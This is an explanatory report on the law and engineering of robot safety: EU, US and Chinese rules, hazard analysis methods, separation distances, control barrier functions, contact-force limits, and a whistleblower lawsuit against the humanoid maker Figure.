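Liability law determines who has to pay when a robot injures someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by then. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly treats software as a product.

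A worker with a broken ankle would struggle to prove a defect in a model with billions of parameters. The directive therefore allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the worker shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer may be liable for a harmful software update or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

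Manufacturers have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. It seems weak if it rests on the fact that nobody can check a large control policy line by line, because engineers know that such policies can fail in unfamiliar situations and can protect people with a separate safety controller.

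The warehouse would not normally be liable under this directive, though it would still have an employer's duties under national law. But if it retrained the policy on its own data without the manufacturer's involvement, a court might consider that a substantial modification and hold the warehouse liable as if it were the manufacturer.

### American agencies

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. OSHA, which cited Ajin USA after Regina Elsea's death, oversees most private workplaces, although some states run their own programmes. It has no specific standard for robots, so its inspectors apply general rules, such as those on lockout and machine guards, and the employer's general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards.

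OSHA can use voluntary standards as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard. In September 2026, the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, completed a series of standards for industrial mobile robots. The last part, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, describes what users must do to operate the robots safely from day to day, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

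The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees home robots. It generally does not approve products before they go on sale, so most of its work begins afterward. A robot that restocks a supermarket is probably not a consumer product, even though it works around shoppers. OSHA would protect the supermarket's employees, but customers might have to rely mainly on state law and the threat of lawsuits.

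The federal government and the states divide responsibility for driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. States decide who may operate the cars on their roads. California, for example, requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles, and companies that carry paying passengers also need permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

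American workers usually cannot sue their employer over an injury, because workers' compensation replaces that right. They can often sue the robot's manufacturer under state law instead, as Robert Williams's family did after his death at Ford.

### China's humanoid standards

China is writing national standards specifically for humanoid robots. The State Administration for Market Regulation has approved the first six, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). All six take effect on 1 April 2027 and are voluntary, so they have the code GB/T instead of GB, the code for mandatory standards.

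One of their recommendations is a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) calls this limit a safety red line, but the standard does not make it compulsory. Slowing the example robots from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s near workers would cut their kinetic energy from 30 joules to 7.5, but would hardly change the energy of a fall, which is about 470 joules.

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed projects to write nine mandatory standards and invited comments from 3 to 9 December (*关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). Manufacturers have no finished texts to follow yet. If a standard takes effect, it will be illegal for companies in China to make, sell or import products that fail it.

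*China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists mechanical and electrical safety, chargers, cryptography and data recording among the subjects of the standards. Mechanical safety is the most obviously relevant to people near a robot, but data recording could also give investigators more evidence than a video alone. The ethics standard would require each robot to carry a tamper-proof identifier so that authorities can trace who is responsible for an incident. The manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it.

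China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued separate guidelines for research and development on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). They call for a means of manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation. This might have helped the engineer whose robot kicked the remote control away, but only if there was a second way to intervene.

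Many more standards are likely. In August, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, Xinhua reported in *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

### How strict the early rules should be

Some people want firm limits before humanoids become common, because bystanders have not agreed to take any risk and the injuries at Chinese robot shows suggest that voluntary precautions are unreliable. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months and thinks the standards are nowhere near ready. He relies heavily on Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells data services and would benefit if robot makers decided they needed more data. Sárosi (2025) provides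 more independent support in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a review of 121 studies which found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology. The review does not show how many injuries this lag has caused.

Others worry that early rules will slow the industry or force it to keep immature designs. The AI Act is an example of the first problem, as the European Union concedes that late standards and unprepared national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. An example of the second is a rule requiring that a robot's power be cut in an emergency, which works well for an arm bolted to the floor but could make a humanoid fall on the person the rule was supposed to protect.

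China's voluntary standards show how hard it is to avoid favouring particular designs. E Lei, whose organisation led drafting of the motion-control section, told Beijing Daily that the standards set minimum requirements rather than upper limits and leave developers free to choose their technology. He argued that a new industry needs guidance early, whereas older industries usually wrote standards after mass production had begun.

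But some of the requirements concern a robot's internal design. Under one of them, a robot should recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. The policy in Boston Dynamics' Atlas produces actions 30 times a second, or about every 33 milliseconds. If the requirement refers to that calculation, Atlas would fail it however well it walked.

Even strict rules may help an industry. The International Federation of Robotics lists safety standards, high costs and weak business cases among the challenges that limit the use of humanoids. A warehouse manager may be more willing to buy a robot, and an insurer to cover it, if a clear standard defines what "safe" means.

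Limits on what a robot can do to people, such as its speed near them or the force of a collision, should remain useful as designs change. There is a good case for setting these limits early wherever robots meet the public, even if the first numbers are cautious and need revision. Detailed rules about a robot's internal workings are harder to justify. Limits on how often robots may fail would also be useful, but regulators have little basis for choosing the numbers while companies publish so little data on operating hours. However, people near the robots bear the risk while regulators wait for better evidence.

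### Rules for three robots

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026, except for the ISO drafts, whose stages are from June 2026.

| | Warehouse humanoid | Home robot | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety standard | ISO 25785-1 (committee draft), if the public stays out | ISO 13482:2014 (revision in final draft) | Vehicle standards, not these robot standards |
| EU product law | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, or radio equipment law for some household appliances | Vehicle approval law; an authority approves the type before sale |
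| EU high-risk AI duties | Through the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, if the AI qualifies | By 2 August 2028 under either law, if the AI qualifies | Through vehicle approval law |
| EU liability | New directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Same | Same |
| US authorities | OSHA or a state workplace agency | Consumer Product Safety Commission | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for the vehicle; states for its operation |
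| China | Six voluntary standards from 1 April 2027; nine mandatory ones proposed | Same, if the robot is a humanoid | Road vehicle rules |

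## Listing hazards and rating risks before use

Whichever of these rules applies, someone has to assess the risks before the robots start work. The usual procedure comes from ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety. In a draft of the next edition, ISO (2025) sets out five steps: define the machine's limits, identify the hazards, estimate each risk, decide whether it needs reducing, and reduce it. The assessor then repeats the steps, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. ISO 10218 builds on this procedure for industrial robots, and Part 2 adds an assessment of contact between moving parts and workers.

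The manufacturer assesses the risks of the robot as a product, and the warehouse operator assesses the risks of using it among the warehouse's own aisles, boxes and staff. If the warehouse operator makes a change that affects safety, it takes on the designer's responsibilities for that change.

### Limits, tasks and people

The limits describe what the robot is for, where it will work, how long its parts should last and who will be near it. In the example warehouse, they would include the largest box, the state of the floor, the 1 m/s speed and the service interval for the joints. ISO's draft adds limits on artificial intelligence, such as the type of data used to train it. If the policy was trained only on closed cardboard boxes, the limits should include that, even if the robot will pick up an open crate when told to.

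The list of people has to include more than operators. ISO separates those who know the hazard well, such as someone working at the next machine, from office staff who know only the site rules and visitors who may know neither the hazard nor the rules. A warehouse also has night cleaners, temporary workers and lorry drivers who come inside to use the toilet.

Next, the assessor lists tasks. ISO names 15 as a minimum, and few of them are part of normal production. They include clearing a jam, restarting after an unplanned stop, finding faults and cleaning, jobs that often appear in the accident record.

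The assessor also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer did not intend but that results from predictable human behaviour. ISO's examples include taking the path of least resistance, reacting by reflex when something goes wrong and giving in to pressure to keep a machine running. A warehouse worker might grab a robot that stumbles, step over one that has fallen or hand one a box that is too big for it.

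### Starting from a broken part or from a command

The assessor can choose how to look for hazards. Adriaensen and Pintelon (2021) noted in *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* that the standards for collaborative robots prescribed no particular method.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the components, the ways each can fail and what each failure would do. If a sensor in the knee freezes, for example, the robot may misplace its foot and fall. *Safety Assessment of Human-Robot Collaborations* describes FMEA as probably the most common method that works upwards from components.

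FMEA is less suited to harm that occurs when nothing is broken. Suppose a robot carries a tall box that hides the floor from its camera. The camera and motors work, and the policy moves the robot forward because no person appears in the camera image. An experienced analyst might list "view blocked" as a way for the camera to fail, but no step in FMEA leads directly to that entry.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, starts from an unsafe command. The analyst draws a diagram of what controls what. In the warehouse, fleet software assigns routes, the learned policy moves the legs, and the safety controller can stop them. The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe.

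| When a command is unsafe | "Walk forward" in the example warehouse |
|---|---|
| It comes at a dangerous moment | A worker is kneeling in the robot's path |
| It does not come when safety requires it | The robot stays in an escape route during a fire |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot sets off after a restart before the worker has left |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot halts in mid-stride and loses its balance |

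Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each of these might happen. The policy might command a step towards the kneeling worker because of a broken camera, which FMEA would also find. But it might do so because of the tall box, or because the fleet software lists the aisle as empty.

*Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017) compared STPA with the American robot industry's task-based assessment, which resembles the ISO procedure. Two teams at an aerospace manufacturer analysed the same new process, in which guided vehicles moved a large product and robots worked on it. The first team, of about 12 people, used the task-based method and listed 53 tasks and 500 hazards in roughly 1,000 working hours.

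The team listed unexpected movement as the cause of a hazard more than 70 times, usually without asking why the machine might move. One of its remedies was for workers to stand clear, which Peper points out is hard to do when the movement is unexpected.

The STPA team had about eight people and took roughly 300 hours. It traced unsafe commands to specific causes. A vehicle's load could block the operator's view, for example, and the safety scanners could miss an obstacle above their field of view. The team also found that a vehicle could run with its scanners switched off without warning the next operator. Workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed scanners that got in the way of production.

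These results favour STPA, but Leveson supervised the thesis, and Peper did not measure whether either analysis prevented injuries. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same vehicle collision avoidance system and got similar results from both. Perhaps STPA adds less when a system has one narrow function and people don't need to climb around it to clear jams.

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied a prototype two-armed robot that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. They combined STPA with SHARD, a method for working out what happens if a robot's action is missing, unwanted, early, late or otherwise wrong. Many of the hazards came from poor timing, premature actions and people misunderstanding what the system was doing, rather than from broken parts. The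 analysis does not show how often any of these would happen in a hospital.

The safety consultancy exida used STPA alongside existing methods to study a warehouse vehicle that carries heavy loads near workers. Combining methods seems sensible for the example warehouse too. The manufacturer can run the FMEA because it knows the robot's parts, and warehouse staff can contribute most to the STPA because they know what people do in the aisles.

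### Rating the risk and choosing measures

For each hazard, the assessor estimates the severity and probability of harm. ISO divides the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the chance that something dangerous happens and the possibility of avoiding harm. Assessors rarely have enough data for exact figures, so most use broad classes such as "slight" and "serious". ISO advises spending effort on reducing risks rather than estimating them with absolute precision.

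If a risk is too high, ISO requires measures in a fixed order. The designer first tries to remove the hazard or make it less dangerous, for example by making the robot lighter or slower, or by moving a maintenance point out of its path. Safeguards such as fences, scanners and protective stops come next. Warnings, instructions and training deal with whatever risk remains.

Design is the only step that can remove a hazard completely. A robot that is too light to hurt anyone stays light, however busy the shift is. Safeguards don't rely on memory, but they can fail, and people may switch them off if they slow the work down, as they did with the scanners at Peper's company. Training is often the cheapest measure and the quickest to introduce, but workers can forget it and visitors won't have had it.

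In practice, teams often rely on less preferred measures. In the task-based assessment that Peper observed, 62% of the measures were administrative, such as training and procedures, and only 4% designed the hazard out. One likely reason is that the assessment came after most of the development work was complete.

### How a rating sets the required reliability

If a safeguard depends on a control system, the risk rating also determines how reliable that system must be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls, defines five performance levels, from a to e. Each corresponds to a range for the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that prevents the safety function from working.

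The last column applies the upper limits to the example fleet's 584,000 working hours a year, assuming one such function in each robot.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit for the fleet, per year |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 58 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 |

A dangerous failure does not necessarily injure anyone. If a robot's protective stop fails in an empty aisle and a self-test detects the fault, the robot can be repaired before a worker needs the stop.

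Designers can find the required level using a graph in the standard, which the automation supplier Festo reproduces in a guide. The graph has two options each for severity, exposure and avoidance. The rating starts at level a and rises two levels if the injury could be serious, one if exposure is frequent, and one if the person would struggle to avoid the harm, so a hazard with all three requires level e.

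Ferraro, Freda and Pera explain in *New standards for industrial robots* (2025) that a robot belongs to ISO 10218-1's class for weak robots only if its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg and it cannot move faster than 250 mm/s or press with more than 50 newtons. The safety functions of robots in this class need only level b. The example robots are far outside these limits.

A safety function is also limited by its weakest part. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a stop that combines a robot's own stop at level b with a gripper's stop at level c. Unless the designer knows the failure probability of each part, they can claim only level b for the combination.

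A performance level does not cover mistakes by the learned policy, which engineers have to estimate from trials. It also does not show that the designer chose the right function. A scanner can meet level e and still miss a kneeling worker if someone mounts it too high.

### A worker kneels in an aisle

Suppose the conveyors in the example warehouse jam 24 times a day, and each time a worker kneels in the aisle to free the box. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A robot turns into the aisle carrying a tall box. Its camera is 1.5 m above the floor, and the top front edge of the box is 0.5 m ahead of the camera at a height of 1.4 m. The lowest line of sight over the box drops by 0.1 m in that half metre, so at a distance of x metres its height is

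h = 1.5 − 0.2x

The kneeling worker is 0.9 m tall, and h falls to 0.9 m only when x reaches 3 m, so anyone kneeling closer than that is hidden. If the robot comes round the corner two metres from the worker, the worker never appears in its camera's view.

The robot could walk into the worker and fall on them. A blow to the head or neck could kill, so the severity is serious. Exposure is high, because 24 jams in 16 hours is 1.5 an hour, and anything above about one an hour is high under the task-based method that Peper describes. The worker is also unlikely to get out of the way. They are facing the conveyor, they need time to stand up, and the robot is moving at four times the 250 mm/s defined as slow in the method. The risk is clearly unacceptable, and if a protective stop were the only safeguard, it would need level e.

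The managers start with design. They repair the guide rail that causes most of the jams and move most of the access hatches to the far side of the conveyors, where no robots walk, so workers now kneel in a robot aisle only twice a day. The managers also limit box size so that the top edge stays below 1.1 m. This makes the line of sight drop much more steeply and shrinks the hidden zone for a kneeling worker from 3 m to 0.75 m.

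The second rating reflects these changes. The injury could still be serious and hard to avoid, but exposure is now low, so the required level falls from e to d.

The next step is to add safeguards. Each robot gets a scanner at shin height, below the box, to trigger a protective stop at level d. The robot has to stop far enough away that it would not hit the worker even if it fell, and that distance depends on its speed and reaction time. Opening one of the remaining hatches also closes the aisle to robots. The aisle stays closed after the hatch is shut, since the worker may still be on the floor. To reopen it, someone has to press a reset button that is out of reach from inside the aisle, at a spot with a clear view of it.

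Training and warnings deal with the remaining risks. Workers learn to check that a lamp shows the aisle is closed before they kneel, and what to do if it doesn't light.

The managers then reassess the aisle. Closing the aisle sends more robots through the next one, so they have to recalculate the exposure there. Workers who tire of walking to the reset button may tape down the hatch switch, which ISO would treat as a foreseeable way to defeat a safeguard. Moving the button closer, but still outside the aisle, would probably work better than a notice forbidding workers to tape the switch.

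Some risk remains. A worker who kneels to tie a shoelace won't open a hatch first, so only the scanner and the box limit will protect them. The managers could accept this risk if tests show that the scanner reliably detects people kneeling or lying down, in dark clothing as well as light. If it doesn't, they should not allow people and robots in the aisle at the same time.

### Where the assessment fails

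The procedure can deal only with uses that someone thought of. ISO leaves out misuse that is not readily predictable, which is reasonable for a machine with one function. Deciding which misuse is predictable is harder for a robot that accepts spoken instructions, because any worker can ask it to do something new, such as hold a ladder. The warehouse can limit the problem by restricting the robots to a list of approved tasks, although this gives up some of the flexibility that made a learned policy attractive.

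Ratings also tend to be optimistic. Peper saw team members disagree widely about severity, exposure and avoidance. To agree, they had to assume particular circumstances, and they usually chose one of the more favourable possibilities. A single judgement can change the required level. If the warehouse's team decided that a kneeling worker would hear the robot and move, the protective stop would need level c instead of d, and the permitted rate of dangerous failures would triple.

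ISO requires assessors to consider the most severe harm that could realistically occur, even if it is unlikely. It also warns against treating a lack of accidents as evidence of low risk, which is especially relevant to humanoids. Including someone who clears jams in the assessment would also help.

Software updates can make even a careful assessment out of date. Under a new section of ISO's draft, the manufacturer must validate any remote update that could affect safety, and affected staff must be told about it in advance. It is difficult to know which updates to a learned policy could affect safety. For example, a new version might carry boxes 30 cm higher because this helps the robot balance. The camera, scanner and safety controller would be unchanged, but the top edge of the largest box would be back at 1.4 m and the hidden zone would be 3 m long again, in all 100 robots at once.

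The warehouse is more likely to notice that a risk rating is out of date if it writes down the assumptions behind each rating as numbers that someone can check. For the kneeling worker, these would include the 1.1 m limit on the box's top edge, the 1 m/s walking speed and the two jams a day. Staff can measure the first two on one robot before updating the rest, and check the third against the jam log.

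## Limiting speed, distance and contact force

A safety controller can enforce some of these limits while the robot is working, whatever the learned policy commands. It needs only a few measurements, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person. The limits protect a person only if the sensors detect that person and the controller is as reliable as its performance level requires.

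The best-known limits are for collaborative robot arms. ISO published them in 2016 as technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and included most of the specification's content in the 2025 revision of ISO 10218. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes the specification's two main rules. Under speed and separation monitoring, a moving robot must not touch anyone, so it has to slow down or stop as people approach. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only gently.

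### How far away a person has to be

The first rule depends on the protective separation distance, the smallest gap that may exist between a person and any moving part that could hurt them:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term is the distance the person walks towards the robot, at speed v_h, while it reacts (T_r) and brakes (T_s). The robot, moving at speed v_r, covers v_r T_r before the brakes act and a further S_s during braking. If it slows steadily, S_s is the braking time multiplied by half its initial speed, the average that *Safe physical HRI* (2019) also uses.

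The other three terms are allowances. C is how far part of a body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Designers assume that a person moves at 1.6 m/s (v_h) unless the system measures the person's actual speed, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). The figure comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards.

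Suppose one of the example robots walks at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and needs total allowances of 0.3 m. The table gives the distance for two braking times.

| Part of the distance | Braking in 0.5 s | Braking in 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel at 1.6 m/s | 0.96 m | 1.76 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's travel during braking | 0.25 m | 0.50 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
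| Total | about 1.6 m | about 2.7 m |

The person's own walking accounts for most of the distance, so slow braking increases it substantially. The extra half second adds 0.25 m to the robot's travel but 0.8 m to the person's. A worker running at 3 m/s would need a gap of about 2.5 m even with the faster braking. Halving the robot's speed also makes it stop sooner, so with the same brakes the distance falls from 1.6 m to about 1 m.

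Allowances for a person's reach and for errors in locating them deserve as much attention as braking distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a separation distance of 0.236 m for the UR10e, a collaborative arm, with a speed setting of 5 m/s, but leaves out both allowances. It also uses a braking distance of 5 cm, although an arm that slowed steadily from 5 m/s in the stated 0.1 s would travel 25 cm. Using 25 cm would bring the total to about 0.44 m. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 m for a smaller arm moving at 0.5 m/s, probably a larger distance because it includes the cameras' delays and errors. For the warehouse robots, 0.3 m may be too little, since a worker's outstretched arm can be well ahead of the shins that the scanner detects.

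A simple way to apply the rule is to divide the floor into zones. In the version that *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes, the robot runs at full speed while people are in the green zone, slows down when someone enters the yellow zone and stops when someone enters the red one. Engineers can also rearrange the formula to give the highest speed allowed at the current gap. If a is the robot's braking deceleration and C now stands for all the allowances, the result is

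v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

With the faster braking (a = 2 m/s²), the robot may walk at 1 m/s when the gap is 1.6 m and at about 0.5 m/s when the gap is 1 m. It must have stopped by the time the gap is 0.46 m.

ISO wrote the formula for arms bolted to the floor, so these figures only illustrate the problem for a walking robot. A two-legged robot may need another step or two to stop without toppling, and carrying a heavy box can change how many. The formula also has no term for a fall. A robot 1.6 m tall that stops in time and then topples can hit someone 1.6 m from its feet. Adding the robot's height to the shorter distance gives more than 3 m, and robots that had to stay that far from everyone might hardly move in a busy aisle.

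### Control barrier functions

Zones change a robot's speed in steps. A control barrier function does it continuously, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The engineer first chooses a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a robot that should stay at least 0.5 m from a person, h could be the gap d minus that distance:

h = d − 0.5

The safe set consists of every state in which h is zero or more. The robot is safe if it can start anywhere in this set and never leave it, a property called forward invariance. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) traces the conditions for forward invariance to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s.

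At the boundary itself, h must not decrease. That alone is not much use to an engineer, because a robot could walk up to the boundary at full speed and would then have to stop instantly. A control barrier function therefore also restricts the robot inside the safe set:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In the general version, αh can be any function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The fastest rate at which the gap may shrink falls toward zero as h does. If α is 1 per second, a gap of 1.5 m may shrink at up to 1 m/s, a gap of 1 m at up to 0.5 m/s, and a gap of 0.5 m not at all. A robot that always approached at the fastest permitted rate would keep getting closer to the 0.5 m boundary without ever reaching it.

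*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states the guarantee as a theorem. The robot stays in the safe set if its controller meets the condition at every point in the set and the controller's commands do not jump abruptly from one state to the next.

The learned policy can still choose most of the robot's movements. At each control step, the software looks for the command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the policy's choice. If the limit is 0.5 m/s, the software leaves a walking command of 0.4 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s. Engineers usually write this search as a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses one to combine a control goal with a safety condition.

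The example is simpler than a real robot, whose motors produce forces. A force changes the robot's acceleration first and its speed only afterwards, so a condition on speed alone may take effect too late. The 2024 survey covers high-order control barrier functions, which apply similar conditions to acceleration and further rates of change. It also covers adaptive ones, for robots whose physical properties are partly unknown, such as a robot that has just picked up a box of unknown weight.

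### When the guarantee fails

If a person approaches the robot at speed v_h, the robot can move towards them at no more than αh − v_h. The table compares this limit with the one from the separation formula, using the same numbers as before. A negative limit means the robot must back away.

| Gap | Separation formula, person approaching at 1.6 m/s | Barrier, person standing still | Barrier, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
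|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.1 m/s | −0.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | −1.1 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.2 m/s | −1.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.04 m/s | 0 | −1.6 m/s |

Suppose the robot can walk backwards at no more than 0.5 m/s. It can only just satisfy the condition when the gap is 1.6 m. If the person is any closer, no command available to the robot satisfies it, so the theorem no longer applies. Even if the robot retreats as fast as it can, the person crosses the 0.5 m boundary one second after the gap reaches 1.6 m. A robot with workers approaching from both ends of an aisle is in a worse position, because backing away from one brings it closer to the other.

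The separation formula is more lenient because the robot only has to have stopped by the time the person reaches it. That is reasonable for an arm, since walking into a stationary arm seldom does much harm, but someone who walks into a two-legged robot might knock it over.

A missed detection is a more basic failure. The software can use only the gap that the sensors measure. If a scanner misses a worker and detects the rack six metres behind them, the robot may walk at full speed until it hits the worker. The proof is still correct, but it applies to the distance to the rack.

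Smaller errors are easier to handle. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) notes that noise and modelling errors can push a robot out of the safe set, but a suitable controller then brings it back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* shows that a disturbed robot can still stay within a somewhat larger set. In the warehouse example, if the gap closes up to 0.2 m/s faster than the software's model predicts, h can fall as low as −0.2, which means a gap of 0.3 m. An engineer who needs 0.5 m can move the boundary out to 0.7 m, though this margin does not protect a worker whom the sensors never detect.

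### How hard a robot may touch someone

If detection fails, the worker is protected only if the collision is weak. Under power and force limiting, the permitted force depends on the part of the body and on whether the person can move away. A person can recoil from a brief impact, but in clamping the robot keeps pressing them against something solid, such as a rack.

A simple model of an impact treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring has stiffness k and represents the soft tissue. Each mass is an effective mass, meaning the mass that resists a push at the point of contact. A hand has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg in ISO/TS 15066 because the wrist and arm give way, whereas the chest has 40 kg. The robot's effective mass m_r and the body part's m_h combine into

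m = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h)

The energy of the collision, ½mv², compresses the spring, which stores F²/2k when the force reaches F. Setting these equal gives the peak force:

F = v√(mk)

The contact force is proportional to the speed but only to the square root of the combined mass. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the same relationship in reverse to convert a limit on transferred energy into a maximum robot speed.

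The next table gives force limits from the 2016 specification. The last column applies the model to one of the example robots, treating its whole 60 kg as a rigid mass.

| Body part | Clamping limit | Brief impact limit | Speed at which the robot reaches the impact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.36 m/s |
| Hand or finger | 140 N | 280 N | 1.3 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 0.18 m/s |
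| Skull or forehead | 130 N | No higher limit | Designers should prevent contact |

A robot that walked into someone's chest at 1 m/s would exert about 775 N, nearly three times the limit. At 0.5 m/s, the speed that China's voluntary standards recommend near people, it would still exert almost 390 N. The real force could be lower because the robot's joints bend, or higher if the hard edge of a loaded box hits first. Padding that halves the overall stiffness reduces the force by 29%.

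An arm can move faster than the whole robot without exceeding the contact limits because its effective mass is lower. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg would reach the chest limit at 0.84 m/s. So a supplier that advertises a "force-limited" arm has not shown that the whole robot is safe to walk into.

Clamping needs a different safeguard because a hand trapped against a rack can't recoil, so the force on it depends mainly on how hard the robot's motors keep pushing. The safety controller has to limit that force, and the worker needs a way to get the hand out. The specification limits pressure as well as force because a sharp edge concentrates force on a small area.

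Both rules can apply to the same robot, and *Safe physical HRI* treats them together. In the example warehouse, a robot could walk at 1 m/s when nobody is near, slow down as a worker approaches, and continue past them at 0.18 m/s instead of stopping. At that speed, a bump would be tolerable anywhere below the neck, judging by the body parts in the table. But ten metres of aisle would take almost a minute instead of ten seconds, so the managers might prefer to send the robot another way.

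### What the pain limits leave out

The pressure limits come mainly from an experiment at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, slowly increasing the force until each person said it had started to hurt. The specification sets the limits for brief impacts at twice the clamping limits, based on a review of other research, because people can generally tolerate a larger force if it lasts only a moment.

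Pain starts well before injury, so the limits are cautious for the people they represent. A robot that exceeds a limit threefold will probably hurt someone but won't necessarily break a bone.

The volunteers included no children. Children's bones and tissues differ from those of adults, and their heads are lower, so a robot's hand that would meet an adult at the waist could hit a five-year-old in the face. The limits therefore don't cover the kicks at Chinese robot shows, whatever the speed of the robots' legs. The sample also provides little information about frail or elderly people, who would be common in a supermarket or a care home.

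Falls are the other major omission. The chest limit of 280 N corresponds to about 1.6 joules stored in the spring, while a toppling warehouse robot releases about 470 joules, roughly 300 times as much. The floor and the robot's body would absorb part of that energy, but not enough to bring the impact close to the limit. A manufacturer could meet every contact limit for a robot's arms and still sell a machine that can seriously injure anyone it falls on.

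### The Figure AI lawsuit

Manufacturers rarely publish how hard their humanoids can hit people. The best-known public claim comes from a lawsuit against the American humanoid maker Figure. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. The claims that follow are his, and Figure disputes them.

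Gruendel says he tested the impact of the Figure 02 humanoid in July 2025. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the robot allegedly moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

The claim about pain is physically plausible. Twenty times the 130 N limit for the skull is 2,600 N. With the specification's values for the head, an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg would reach that force at about 4.4 m/s, which is fast but possible for a robot. But pain thresholds vary across the body, and the force needed to break a skull depends on the size and hardness of whatever hits it. To check Gruendel's figures, an independent engineer would need to know which thresholds he used, which part of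 the robot hit the sensor and whether that part was padded.

The complaint also describes near misses. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator door beside an employee and left a gash about 6 mm deep. Another came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking someone in the head, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post summarising the filing. Gruendel says that Figure had no system for recording such events and that its robots could not reliably detect people nearby. If that is true, a limit based on distance would have given employees little protection, so the force of a blow would have mattered more.

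Gruendel also alleges that Figure showed investors a detailed safety plan, then weakened it after they had invested. He says he warned executives that this could look fraudulent. He further alleges that the company abandoned a project to certify the robot's emergency stop and removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

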